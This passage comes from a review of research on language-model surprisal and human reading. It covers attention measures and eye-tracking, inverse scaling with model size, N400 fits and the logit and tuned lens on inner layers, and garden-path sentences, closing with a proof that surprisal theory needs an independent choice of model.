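Mielczarek and Kallmeyer, in *Aggregated Transformer Attention Measures Predict Reading Times Beyond Surprisal*, analysed eye movements from the Provo corpus. They trained a model similar to GPT-2 Medium and calculated the entropy of its attention and three other attention measures. Each measure added roughly 3 milliseconds per standard deviation to go-past time, about a third of the effect of surprisal. These effects disappeared when the measures were normalised for context length, and also when the word's position in the sentence was added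 to the regression. Mielczarek and Kallmeyer point out that position might itself reflect a growing load on memory, but in that case a simple word count would predict these data as well as attention does. The effect that Yoshida and colleagues found survived a control for position, and it is not yet clear whether the difference comes from the reading task, the model or the corpus.

### Memory without loss

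A transformer keeps the key and value of every earlier word unchanged while the word is in its context window, whereas readers' memory of earlier words fades. Oh and Linzen (2026) list this stronger short-term memory as one reason models now predict upcoming words far better than people can, and they call for models with human-like memory. Timkey and Linzen's model retrieves only once per word, but what it stores does not fade either. They suggest adding a mask that gives older words less weight.

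Limiting models' memory has not reliably made them more like human readers. Timkey and Linzen cite a 2022 study in which shortening the context improved the fit to reading times. However, *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* compares transformers trained with and without fading memory on an amount of text realistic for a child. Fading memory helped the models learn language but made their surprisal a worse predictor of reading times, and existing explanations of inverse scaling did not account for this. *Lossy-Context Surprisal* instead builds forgetting into the definition of surprisal, as covered in the discussion of garden-path sentences.

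*Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) reports that recurrent models, which lack attention, match transformers at predicting measures of human comprehension. A good fit from transformer surprisal is therefore no longer evidence for attention in particular, though researchers once took it as a hint that people retrieve words in a similar way. These findings do not affect the entropy results, which concern the attention weights themselves.

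### Whether the weights show what the model uses

A high attention weight does not guarantee that a word influences the output. The head multiplies each weight by the word's value, so a weight of 0.6 on a value of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.2 on a value of length 2 contributes one of length 0.4. Yoshida and colleagues therefore used weights adjusted for the length of the values. In higher layers, the vector at "cup" also contains information from the words before it, so a head that attends to "cup" retrieves information about more than that word. In Ryu's ablations of GPT-2, a head's preference for plausible nouns did little to predict how much the model depended on that head. Ryu and Lewis acknowledged in 2022 that they still needed to change attention patterns directly and test whether surprisal changed as a result.

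Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, in *A Rational Neural Network Model of Memory Retrieval for Syntactic Dependency Resolution*, test which cues their model uses for retrieval by changing the words stored in its memory. The model is a parser with a single attention head, trained to predict words, build the sentence's structure and retrieve the correct word for each grammatical link. They process "The poster with the slogan is" and save the query at "is". They then replace the stored words with those from "The posters with the slogan" and apply the same query. If the weight on the subject falls, the query must have been matching grammatical number.

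In the sentences tested, changing the subject's number or meaning made no difference, and the only nouns that interfered were subjects that did not yet have a verb. Ordinary sentences rarely have several of these at once, but sentences with nested clauses do. In "The fact that the doctor who the lawyer distrusted cured the patient was surprising", both "fact" and "doctor" still lack a verb when the reader reaches "cured". The model correctly predicted more difficulty with deeper nesting. It also predicted that meaning would help most in deeply nested sentences. In this example, meaning identifies "doctor" as the subject of "cured" because a fact cannot cure a patient, but it would not help with "annoyed", which fits either noun.

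This is a problem for the retrieval account of the shattered letter. The cup belongs to a phrase describing the butler and does not need a verb, so a reader who retrieved words as this model does would skip it and retrieve "letter". The illusion would then have to arise after retrieval, perhaps in the late check that Shi and Phillips propose. But Timkey and colleagues trained their model to retrieve the right word and tested its cues on grammatical sentences, so it describes how an efficient reader would search memory. A model of human retrieval also has to explain why people in Laurinavichyute and von der Malsburg's experiments accepted "cuts" more often after "The drawer with the knife" than after "The drawer with the handle".

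## Model size, training and internal layers

Language models predict text better as their developers add parameters and training data, and for some years this also seemed to make them better models of readers. Goodkind and Bicknell (2018) found a linear relation between a model's perplexity (lower means better prediction) and how well its surprisal fitted reading times. In *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension* (2020), Wilcox and colleagues tested over two dozen models, varying the architecture and the amount of training text separately. Models that predicted the next word better generally fitted reading times better, although architecture also made some difference.

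### When better prediction stopped helping

The trend reversed as models grew. GPT-2 Small fits reading times better than GPT-3. Oh and Schuler (2023) found that the Pythia models' fit to reading times improved until step 1,000 of training, or about 2 billion tokens, and then declined for the rest of the 300 billion. The early studies are consistent with this because, as Michaelov and Levy point out, the word-count models in some of them learned from only about 1 billion tokens, fewer than the 2 billion after which Pythia's fit declined.

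The main explanation for the worse fit of larger models is that, with more parameters and more text, they learn to predict rare words that readers still find difficult. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (Lin and Schuler, 2025) summarises the evidence. Larger models give lower surprisal to nouns and adjectives, and a 2024 follow-up by Oh and others traced the worse fit to word frequency.

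An invented example shows why a regression can't simply correct for this. Suppose that readers spend 24 milliseconds longer on "isthmus" than on "bridge", after allowing for length. A small model assigns the two words surprisals of 12 and 4 bits, so a slope of 3 milliseconds per bit reproduces the difference. A larger model, which is better at predicting geographical terms, assigns them 5 and 3 bits, so the slope would have to be 12. But that slope would exaggerate the differences among common words, whose surprisal has hardly changed. The fitted slope therefore falls between the two values and predicts reading times that are too short for the rare words. If the larger model had halved the surprisal of every word, the slope would have doubled and the fit would have stayed the same.

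Two other findings support this account. Adding word frequency and word-pair statistics to the regression improves the fit more for models that are better at prediction, which is expected if surprisal from those models has lost information about frequency. Oh and colleagues also showed that inverse scaling is not caused by test passages appearing in the training data.

### Larger models and brain imaging

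Lin and Schuler asked whether inverse scaling also occurs in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The signal lags by several seconds, so it shows where activity happens much better than when. The researchers took surprisal from 17 models in the GPT-2 (2019), GPT-Neo (2021) and OPT (2022) families. In the first dataset, 78 people listened to stories while a scanner recorded activity in their language areas every two seconds. To align words with scans, they spread each word's surprisal over the following seconds according to the usual shape of the blood response. In the second dataset, a few people read short passages. It had one value per sentence, and the researchers used the surprisal of each sentence's last word.

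Larger models fitted worse in both datasets (p < 0.01 and p < 0.05). The second result is less reliable, because it was no longer significant when the researchers averaged over participants and because a sentence's last word is a crude stand-in for the whole sentence. The regressions also did not control for word frequency. If the blood signal responds to frequency as well as predictability, smaller models would fit better simply because their surprisal follows frequency more closely. Lin and Schuler expect newer and larger models to fit substantially worse, but they did not test any.

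### Reading times and word pairs

Michaelov and Levy propose that reading times depend mostly on very local statistics. An n-gram is a sequence of n words. Unigram surprisal uses no context, bigram surprisal uses only the previous word, and trigram surprisal uses the previous two. They hypothesize that transformers fit reading times best when their predictions are most similar to those of n-gram models, and fit worse once they learn to use more of the context.

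They first tested surprisal without a neural network, by counting word sequences in six text collections ranging from tens of billions to trillions of tokens. They correlated this n-gram surprisal with the average reading times of 2,449 words in the Provo corpus. Unigram and bigram surprisal correlated best with most measures of reading time, and bigrams were clearly best for first fixations. Sequences of three, four and five words did progressively worse. Larger text collections worsened the fit for these longer sequences but not for unigrams or bigrams, so more data is not harmful in itself.

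For each saved copy of the Pythia models, they then correlated the copy's surprisal with bigram surprisal and with reading time. Over training, the two correlations rose and fell almost together. Across the copies, the two correlations correlated with each other at 0.993 for first-pass time and 0.984 for go-past time. First fixations and total times followed trigram surprisal more closely. The results were similar for the 14 readers in GECO and for two other model families, one of them from 2025. With bigrams, the correlation was never below 0.87.

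The explanation rests on the timing of eye movements. Suppose a reader lands on one word at time zero, looks at it for 250 milliseconds, takes 40 milliseconds to move to the next word, and looks at that for 250 more. The eyes leave the second word at 540 milliseconds. The brain needs at least 110 milliseconds to prepare an eye movement, so it must decide to move on by about 430 milliseconds (Michaelov and Levy put the limit at 450). By then the N400 to the first word is still under way, and any later process of integration has hardly begun. The reader therefore can't base the time spent on the second word on a full understanding of everything up to and including the first, but an expectation based on word pairs requires only that the reader has recognised the first word.

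This is a good argument that the most recent word has had little influence on meaning by the time the eyes move on, but a weaker one that readers ignore earlier words, which they have had time to integrate. Michaelov and Levy accept that earlier context can matter, and suggest that its effect is hard to measure in coherent natural text. Brothers and Kuperberg's experiment shows that it matters in other texts. Their contexts for "glasses" ended in the same words, so a bigram model gives "glasses" the same surprisal after each one, but people read it faster when the sentence began by mentioning poor vision.

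The correlations need some caution too. The match over training also fits the account based on rare words, because two quantities that both rise until about step 1,000 and then fall will correlate almost perfectly, whatever the reason. The n-gram comparison on the Provo corpus used correlations without controls, which favours unigrams and bigrams because long words are both rare and slow to read. The best neural models correlated slightly better with reading times than raw n-grams did. Michaelov and Levy suggest that neural models may estimate the probabilities of rare sequences more smoothly, or capture basic relations of meaning between words.

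### The N400 improves where reading times get worse

*The more human-like the language model*, an early comparison of 43 transformers, reports that OPT-6.7B (2022) and GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters) were reliably the best at predicting the N400. This suggests that larger models do not simply move away from human language processing, since their fit to the N400 should then decline as well.

In *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, Michaelov and Bergen (2026) compared the two measures using the same models. They calculated surprisal with Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at stages of training from none to 300 billion tokens. They used it to predict the N400 in nine published studies and reading times in four published datasets, including the Dundee and Provo corpora. They then tested how the fit of these regressions, measured by AIC, changed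 with model size and training.

| Stage of training | Fit to reading times | Fit to the N400 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 billion tokens | Improves with training (χ² = 10.21, p = 0.030) | Poor throughout, with no change |
| After 2 billion tokens | Worsens with training (χ² = 10.19, p = 0.030) and with model size (χ² = 11.20, p = 0.025) | Improves with training (χ² = 24.02, p = 0.0001) and with model size (χ² = 24.31, p < 0.0001); training helps larger models more (χ² = 8.87, p = 0.044) |

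The two measures therefore diverge at about the same point in training. Michaelov and Bergen also compared the models' scores on standard tests of language ability. In the first 2 billion tokens, the models improved most at simple next-word prediction. After that, their gains were increasingly in producing text that makes sense as a whole. The researchers suggest that reading times reflect surface statistics and the N400 reflects meaning more strongly. An earlier version of the N400 analysis in Michaelov's dissertation used tests such as HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and PiQA, which covers everyday physical knowledge.

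The result is strong evidence that psychometric fit on one measure does not carry over to another. The explanation is less certain, because the two kinds of data also come from different texts. N400 experiments usually vary how well one critical word fits its sentence, and the sentence is often written for the purpose. Inverse scaling was found in reading times for ordinary prose. Sensitivity to wider context should help more with the experimental sentences, whichever measure is used. A fair test needs both measures on the same sentences, which a few datasets described below provide.

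A larger model can fit better on average and still get some contrasts wrong. In the German menu experiment, Krieger and colleagues found that the smallest model matched the N400 and the largest did not.

### Doubts about scale and brain potentials

Quach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding EEG Signals to Examine Human-Like Next-Word Prediction Behaviour in Language Models*, are more sceptical about scale. They predicted people's EEG responses from each word's surprisal and from whether the word was the predictor's first guess, calculating both measures for language models and for people's cloze answers. The more advanced models guessed the next word about as accurately as people did. Only surprisal showed a possible relation to the brain responses, especially for content words such as nouns and verbs. The researchers conclude that adding parameters and computing power does not consistently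 bring models closer to human processing.

This conflicts with Michaelov and Bergen less than it first appears to. In an earlier version of the study, *Using EEG Signals to Examine Next-Word Predictability of Language Models in Reading* (Quach, 2024), the models were n-grams, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Participants read articles, and the main comparison averaged over all electrodes from 100 milliseconds before each word to 500 after it. That period includes the N400 but also much unrelated activity, which would hide a modest benefit of scale. The conclusion is also only that improvement is not consistent, which is compatible with an average improvement across nine experiments. Quach's result still leaves open whether larger models predict the N400 better in continuous text.

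### Reading a prediction from an inner layer

All the results so far use the probabilities that a model produces after its last layer. A transformer also has an intermediate state for each word after every layer, and researchers can turn that state into a prediction too. The simplest method, the logit lens, takes the list of numbers $h_l$ that a layer $l$ has computed and feeds it directly into the model's final step, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

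$$p_l(w) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(h_l)\big)_w$$

The matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the rescaled state. The softmax converts these scores into probabilities.

An invented model has a vocabulary of two words, in which the row for "butter" is (2, 0) and the row for "socks" is (0, 2). This example leaves out the rescaling. If the state after "He spread the warm bread with" is (0.5, 0.3) at an early layer, the scores are 1 and 0.6, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, and "socks" has a surprisal of 1.3 bits. If the state at the last layer is (1.5, 0), the scores are 3 and 0, and the surprisal of "socks" is 4.4 bits.

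The logit lens can give misleading results for early layers, because an early layer may represent information differently from the last one. The tuned lens corrects for this by adding a linear conversion for each layer. Researchers fit the conversion on ordinary text to bring the layer's prediction as close as possible to the final one. They use no data from human readers, so any match with readers was not trained into it.

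Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, applied the logit lens to 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with up to 66 billion parameters, and the tuned lens to 14 of them. They used 15 datasets of reading times, N400s and Maze task results. In the Maze task, people build a sentence by choosing each next word from two options, so they must decide on each word before moving on. The table shows the tuned-lens results as the average gain in log-likelihood from adding surprisal, multiplied by 1,000. The values are comparable within a row but not between rows.

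| Measure and text | First fifth of layers | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze duration, newspaper editorials | 17.1 | 15.4 | 10.5 |
| Self-paced reading, stories | 16.9 | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| Maze task, same stories | 9.7 | 24.2 | 39.6 |
| Self-paced reading, sentences from novels | 15.8 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Gaze duration, same sentences | 16.3 | 11.9 | 5.6 |
| N400, same sentences | 11.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |

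Early layers fitted reading times best, and late layers fitted the N400 and the Maze task best. The last three rows, which come from the novel sentences that Frank and colleagues used, help with the question that Michaelov and Bergen's data left open. The measures differ even on the same text, so materials alone don't explain the difference between reading times and the N400. With the logit lens, however, the first fifth of layers fitted the N400 to these sentences better than the last fifth (57.5 against 32.3). The best-fitting layers also depend on the text, since late layers fitted gaze durations better than early ones for one set of sentences from a psycholinguistic experiment.

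### Large models with the best layer chosen

When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's last layer, larger models did not consistently fit the human data better than smaller ones. When they used each model's best layer, fit tended to increase with size, and the average correlation between size and fit was significantly above zero. The main exception was the Maze task on the stories, which larger models still fitted worse. The researchers conclude that earlier work underestimated how human-like large models are, and that larger models in effect contain smaller, more plausible ones.

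Choosing the best layer after seeing the results favours larger models because they have more layers to choose from (the models tested had between 6 and 64). Kuribayashi and colleagues partly address this by calculating the share of inner layers that beat the best last-layer result in the same model family. For the reading data, this share was typically about 80 per cent, though lower for some Pythia models. The improvement therefore does not depend on one layer that happened to do well. A stricter test would choose the layer on one dataset and evaluate it on another.

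Using an inner layer instead of the last one reduced errors mostly at long, infrequent words, which larger models predict too well. Surprisal from early layers was also closer to bigram surprisal, and the resemblance weakened steadily with depth (a correlation of −0.92). An early layer of a large model, a Pythia model trained on only 2 billion tokens and a bigram model all seem to fit reading times for much the same reason, their limited use of context. Kuribayashi and colleagues compare this to the limits of human working memory. That comparison goes beyond the data, because an early layer can attend to every earlier word but does less with them.

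Results are weaker in languages other than English. When five multilingual XGLM models (2022) were tested on thirteen languages, the layer that best fitted gaze durations came before the last one in about 85 per cent of cases. But the best layers were later than in English, and larger models still fitted worse in several languages. The researchers suspect that multilingual models process other languages partly through English in their middle layers.

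### Late layers for difficult sentences

Early layers have an advantage in ordinary prose but could do worse where grammar matters. Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, tested this with sentences that are hard to parse, such as "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm". Readers slow down at "remained", where they discover that someone fed the lamb to the girl. The control sentence adds "who was" before "fed", which makes the structure clear before readers reach "remained".

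The data came from a web experiment with over 2,000 people and included 24 pairs of sentences for each of five constructions. For each layer of 19 models, the researchers fitted a regression on unrelated sentences to convert surprisal into a predicted slowdown in milliseconds. Early layers predicted almost no slowdown because their surprisal at "remained" was nearly the same in both versions. The researchers suggest that surprisal in an early layer mainly reflects the fact that "the lamb remained" is a normal sequence of words. Later layers predicted a larger slowdown, but no layer of any model came close to the human slowdown for every construction, and all of them underestimated it on average.

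In a second analysis, the researchers compared the fit of each layer of the largest Pythia model at different points in the sentences. Earlier layers fitted best everywhere except around the difficult word in the ambiguous sentences, where deeper layers did. They infer that people usually read with fairly weak predictions and switch to deeper processing when a sentence requires it. They also found that the change in surprisal between a shallow and a deep layer is a useful extra predictor of reading times.

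The idea of two modes is plausible but incomplete. A model that uses early layers for easy words and late layers for hard ones needs a rule for deciding which words are hard, and the researchers leave that rule for later work. Without it, choosing a layer requires already knowing where readers slow down.

### Using a layer's whole state

Surprisal reduces a layer's output to one number per word. *Probing for Reading Times* instead uses every number in that output as a predictor, which for the multilingual model mGPT means 2,048 per word. An ordinary regression with so many predictors could fit chance patterns in the data, so the study adds a penalty that keeps the coefficients small and tests each regression on passages not used to fit it.

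In English, the states of early layers predicted first fixations and gaze durations better than surprisal did, while surprisal remained at least competitive for total reading time. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, single-number measures such as surprisal often did as well as the full state or better. These results are consistent with a link between early layers and early stages of reading, at least in English. But they are weaker evidence about prediction than the lens results, because the state at a word already contains the word itself. It can therefore reflect spelling, word class or anything else that affects how long people look, whereas surprisal depends only on how expected the word was.

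Most claims that larger models match the brain better also come from comparisons that use whole states. *Scale matters*, for example, reports that models with billions of parameters match neural responses to natural language better than models with millions. Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, argue that such comparisons are unfair because the states of larger models also contain more numbers, each of which becomes a predictor. A regression with 5,000 predictors has more chances to find a useful one than a regression with 500.

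They first reproduced the usual finding that larger models fit better, using 25 models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3 (both 2025). The improvement was significant in three of the five datasets, two of reading times and one of fMRI. They then compared fully trained Pythia models with untrained copies, which have the same number of predictors but random weights. In most datasets, larger untrained models also fitted better than smaller ones. The advantage of trained models over untrained ones shrank with size, and on most datasets it fell to zero at a few billion parameters.

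This is convincing evidence that a longer list of numbers improves the fit by itself, but weaker evidence that training makes large models worse matches for people. One of the fMRI datasets had only about 200 to 300 sentences per person for fitting regressions with up to 9,216 predictors, and such regressions are unstable regardless of what the model has learned. Lin and colleagues mention another study that selected a fixed number of units from each network and found that model size made no difference.

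### How unlike readers are large models?

Oh and Linzen argue that large language models are becoming less useful for studying reading because they predict words better than people can. They attribute this to more training text and better memory for both that text and the passage at hand. The evidence supports them when last-layer surprisal is used to predict reading times for ordinary English prose. The decline appears in several model families and reading datasets, and leakage does not explain it.

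The broader claim that large models are unlike people does not follow. The N400 results are evidence against it, and early layers of large models fit reading times about as well as small models do. But this fit does not justify calling those layers human-like, since a table of word pairs fits reading times nearly as well. These similar fits are mainly evidence about reading times, which seem to respond to a shallow kind of predictability in easy text.

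No single layer matches people on every measure. Kuribayashi and colleagues propose that fast human responses correspond to early layers and slow ones to late layers. Their exploratory analysis of the P600 and of later eye movements did not confirm this pattern, so it may hold only for the four measures they studied most closely. If it does hold, researchers should be able to choose a layer before they see the human data and use it to predict new reading times or N400s.

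Nearly all of this evidence comes from models released between 2019 and 2023 with at most 66 billion parameters. Outsiders can't apply a lens to the strongest models of 2026, because companies do not release those models' internal states. It is unknown whether the fit to the N400 keeps improving at that scale, and the German experiments give some reason to expect that it will not.

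## Garden-path sentences and whether surprisal theory can fail

Surprisal theory predicts that each bit of surprisal slows readers by the same amount in sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell" as it does anywhere else. Researchers can therefore measure the slowdown per bit in ordinary sentences and use it to predict the garden-path effect, the slowdown when readers have to abandon their first analysis. *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty* (van Schijndel and Linzen, 2021) tests this on three kinds of sentence, each paired with a control version that restores the missing words or comma.

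| What is missing | Sentence | Mean slowdown per word | Extra surprisal needed at 2 ms per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "that" | The employees understood the contract would be changed | 15 ms | 7.5 bits |
| a comma | Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset | 28 ms | 14 bits |
| "who were" | The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid | 22 ms | 11 bits |

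The slowdowns were measured in online self-paced reading, with 73 people for the soldiers example and 224 for the other two. Each is an average over three words (for example, "was very upset"), starting with the one that reveals the sentence's true structure.

The same people also read ordinary sentences, for which Van Schijndel and Linzen calculated surprisal with a 2018 recurrent network trained on 80 million words of Wikipedia. In a regression, reading time rose by about 2 milliseconds per bit. This increase is spread over the next three words, at 1.1, 0.4 and 0.4 milliseconds per bit, so the last column of the table gives minimums. For the missing comma to produce 14 bits, "was" would have to be about 16,000 times less probable without the comma than with it.

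The network's surprisal predicted a slowdown in all three cases, but a far smaller one than readers showed. Readers also slowed more for the missing comma than for the missing "that", whereas the network predicted a slightly larger slowdown for the missing "that". Changing the slope that relates surprisal to reading time cannot correct this order.

The network seems to have been a reasonable choice. It regularly gave words more than 18 bits of surprisal, so it could assign the low probabilities that the theory needs. After the ambiguous beginnings, it favoured continuations that fit the wrong reading, such as a full stop after "warned about the dangers". A second network, trained on the simpler sentences of soap operas, gave much the same results. The test was also lenient because the human effects were unusually small (an earlier laboratory study found 70 milliseconds for the missing comma).

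The larger study, *Surprisal does not explain syntactic disambiguation difficulty* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024), used self-paced reading times from 2,000 people. According to Yoshida and colleagues' summary, surprisal predicted only about a tenth to a thirtieth of the slowdown. The worst case is "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", which omits "who was" after "girl". Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) calculate in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* that GPT-2's surprisal was about 4 bits higher than in the control, which predicts a slowdown of 8 milliseconds at 2 milliseconds per bit. Readers took over 300 milliseconds longer. At that slope, 300 milliseconds would need 150 bits, or a word about 10<sup>45</sup> times less probable than in the control. Surprisal also failed to predict which construction and which individual sentences were hardest.

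One possible repair is to give grammar more weight. Part of a word's surprisal comes from its grammatical role and part from the particular word, and the role may affect readers more than it affects a language model's surprisal. Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) tested this idea in *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* and found that the predicted slowdowns were still too small.

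### Wrong probabilities or a wrong theory

These failures may occur because the language models give "remained" a higher probability than readers do, in which case the theory could be right about readers. Or the theory may be wrong, because readers do some work that a word's probability does not reflect.

On older theories, readers pursue one analysis, or a few, and have to rebuild the sentence when it fails, a process called reanalysis. This gives a reason for the order of difficulty. To recover from the missing comma, a reader has to move "the instructor" from one clause to another, whereas "the contract" stays inside the same verb phrase. Surprisal theory is simpler because it uses one mechanism for all sentences, but it has to derive the order from probabilities alone.

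### Do models keep too many parses open?

A language model's probabilities might be wrong because it can hold more analyses of a sentence than a person can. Suppose that after "The girl fed the lamb", a model gives the usual reading a probability of 0.95 and the reading in which someone fed the girl the lamb 0.05. The next word, "remained", has a probability of 0.00001 under the usual reading and 0.02 under the other. Its combined probability is about 0.001, so its surprisal is about 10 bits. For a reader who had dropped the unlikely reading, the surprisal would be 16.6 bits.

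Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this with recurrent neural network grammars, which predict a sentence's structure along with its words. They varied the beam width, which is the number of analyses the grammar keeps after each word, from 1 to 1,000. They trained twenty models, half of them on 100 million words chosen to resemble what a child hears and reads. In the most extreme condition, they kept 1,000 analyses of each ambiguous sentence and deleted every one with the correct structure, which forced the model into the garden-path reading.

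Narrowing the beam increased the predicted garden-path effect, which was largest at widths of about 2 to 10. At a width of 1 the effect was smallest, because the analyses were so poor that the critical word was surprising in both versions of a sentence. Every prediction fell far short of the human slowdown, even in the forced condition. The invented example shows why, since losing the correct reading adds 6.6 bits of surprisal, which gives a predicted slowdown of only 13 milliseconds.

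Reading times for ordinary sentences are also evidence against the idea. Surprisal predicted them better with wide beams, which keep more analyses, though widths beyond about 25 added little. No fixed limit on the number of analyses therefore suits both ordinary and garden-path sentences. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen conclude that readers need a further mechanism such as reanalysis.

Surprisal in the forced condition depends on how much probability a neural network leaves for words that its current analysis rules out. A strict grammar would leave none, so "remained" would have infinite surprisal. The experiment therefore shows that limiting the number of parses does not solve the problem for these models, but it doesn't set an upper limit on surprisal for all models.

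### Moving on and going back

Self-paced readers usually can't return to earlier words, so the time before a single key press includes everything they do to resolve a problem. Eye tracking distinguishes moving on from going back. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the sentences from the 2024 study with 368 readers and compared eye movements with 409 sets of surprisal estimates, from models including GPT-2 (2019) and Pythia (2023). The table gives the increase over the control sentences, averaged over the three constructions.

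| Measure | Critical word: readers | Critical word: closest model | Next word: readers | Next word: closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word when the eyes then move on | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| How often the eyes go back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Time until the eyes pass the word, when they first go back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicted roughly the whole slowdown when readers kept reading forward. The one clear exception was sentences that omitted "who was", where readers took 33 milliseconds longer on the next word and GPT-2 predicted 11. When readers went back to earlier words, every model's predictions were far off, and larger models did worse than smaller ones.

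Replacing the straight line between surprisal and reading time with a curve would not help. Timkey, Huang and colleagues took words with similar GPT-2 surprisal, between 12 and 15 bits, and measured how long readers took to get past the next word when they looked back at earlier text. The mean was 802 milliseconds in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences. A function of surprisal alone would have to predict similar times for both.

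This is good evidence that the theory is incomplete, because it also limits what better probabilities could explain. To explain the 313 milliseconds, a model would need a surprisal difference about ten times as large as current models give. With the same slopes, it would then predict a slowdown of around 120 milliseconds when readers move on, but the observed slowdown is 17 milliseconds.

*Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) proposes a replacement for surprisal. Levy's proof, described earlier, equates surprisal with the change in a reader's beliefs about whole sentences, including their words. The new measure includes only the change in beliefs about grammatical structure. "The dog chased the cat" and "The dog chased the table" have the same structure, so their last words cause similar updates despite very different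 surprisals. A parser built on RoBERTa (2019) supplies the beliefs, with the words not yet read masked, much as dashes hide them in self-paced reading.

They report that the new measure fits garden-path reading times better than surprisal does. But the size of an update depends on a parameter, α, that controls how heavily the measure counts a shift between two strongly held analyses. With α close to 1, the update can never exceed the word's surprisal, so predicting larger effects requires a larger α or a steeper slope. A convincing test would fix α and the slope in advance.

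### Fine-tuning GPT-2 on reading times

Yoshida and colleagues took the opposite approach and changed the probabilities. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (2019), meaning that they trained an existing model further, on reading times from the 2024 garden-path experiment. Each training step worked as follows:

1. Calculate the surprisal of each word under the current model.
2. Estimate the milliseconds per bit from the words outside the critical region.
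3. Use this slope to predict the reading time of nearly every word, including the critical ones.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the squared errors.

They also penalised any change in the slope from its original value. Without this penalty, the model lowered the surprisal of ordinary words, which increased the number of milliseconds per bit and so inflated the predicted slowdowns.

The researchers tested the model only on sentences it had not trained on. In each of 23 rounds, they set aside one pair of sentences from each construction and trained the model on pairs that shared neither the ambiguous verb nor any critical word with the pairs they had set aside. The training text averaged only 1,645 words per round. The table shows how much of the human slowdown GPT-2 Small predicted at the word after the critical one.

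| What is missing | Before fine-tuning | After | After fine-tuning on this construction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "who was" | 7% | 73% | 67% |
| "that" | 19% | 83% | 73% |
| a comma | 15% | 73% | 54% |

Fine-tuning also corrected the predicted order of difficulty. Training on one construction improved predictions for the others. After training on sentences without "who was", the model predicted a slowdown of 51.5 milliseconds for a missing "that", up from 9.6, and 48.9 for a missing comma, up from 18.1. Surprisal from the fine-tuned models also predicted reading times better on three datasets of ordinary text. However, the models became somewhat worse at predicting the text itself, with average surprisal per word rising from 5.7 to 6.3 bits on one dataset. Their accuracy on a test of grammatical knowledge also fell, from 82 to 80 per cent.

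A method that could reproduce any reading difficulty would prove little, so the researchers tested it on one that memory seems to cause. People read "attacked" slowly in relative clauses such as "The reporter that the senator attacked". GPT-2's surprisal predicts faster reading there than in the easier version, because a verb is easy to expect after "that the senator". After fine-tuning on 24 pairs of harder and easier versions, the models reproduced at most 22 per cent of the human effect (in GPT-2 Large), and in most cases they fitted ordinary reading times less well than before.

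Yoshida and colleagues conclude that language models exist whose surprisal explains most of the garden-path effect. This weakens the argument that the theory must be wrong because every available model fails, but it does not show that readers have these probabilities. Transfer among the three constructions is also a fairly easy test, since each contains a verb after a noun that readers had taken as an object. Another problem is that self-paced reading times average over occasions when a reader continued and occasions when something went wrong, while fine-tuning attributes all of that time to the probability of one word. The fine-tuned models should therefore overestimate the slowdown when readers' eyes move on, which nobody seems to have checked.

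Yoshida and colleagues worry about what their own result implies. If any training procedure counts, there may always be a model that fits, and surprisal theory could never fail. Van Schijndel and Linzen anticipated this problem in 2021 by imagining a network that recognises each construction and divides the probability of the critical word by whatever factor fits. Yoshida and colleagues suggest limiting how a model may get its probabilities, for instance by training it only on natural text, in amounts that a person could have read or heard. Alternatively, the theory could require that the competing analyses are actually present in the reader's mind. Surprisal and reanalysis would then be rival explanations, because a reader who already holds the correct analysis would not need to rebuild it.

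### Cotterell's proof

Cotterell shows that the worry is justified in principle. Let $d(w, c)$ be the difficulty of word $w$ in context $c$, which can be any pattern of non-negative numbers. Define a language model by

$$q(w \mid c) = \frac{e^{-d(w,c)}}{\sum_v e^{-d(v,c)}}$$

where the sum runs over every word $v$ that could come next. Suppose that only three words are possible, with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3.

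| Difficulty | $e^{-d}$ | Probability | Surprisal (nats) | Difficulty minus surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.24 | 1.41 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.09 | 2.41 | 0.59 |

The middle column adds up to 1, as probabilities must, and difficulty equals surprisal plus a constant. Surprisal theory therefore holds exactly for these three words, and it would have held for any other three difficulty values. The proof has one technical condition: the difficulty of reaching the end of a sentence must not grow too fast with the sentence's length. This ensures that the model's sentences eventually end. The slowdowns observed at the ends of sentences do not appear to grow with length.

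The claim that difficulty rises linearly with surprisal rules nothing out until someone specifies which language model supplies the surprisal. Cotterell compares it with "survival of the fittest", which is empty if fitness just means leaving many offspring. Philosophers of biology solved this problem by defining fitness as a tendency to leave offspring that follows from an organism's traits and environment. Biologists can study those traits and that environment without counting offspring. Surprisal theory similarly needs an independent reason for choosing a particular model.

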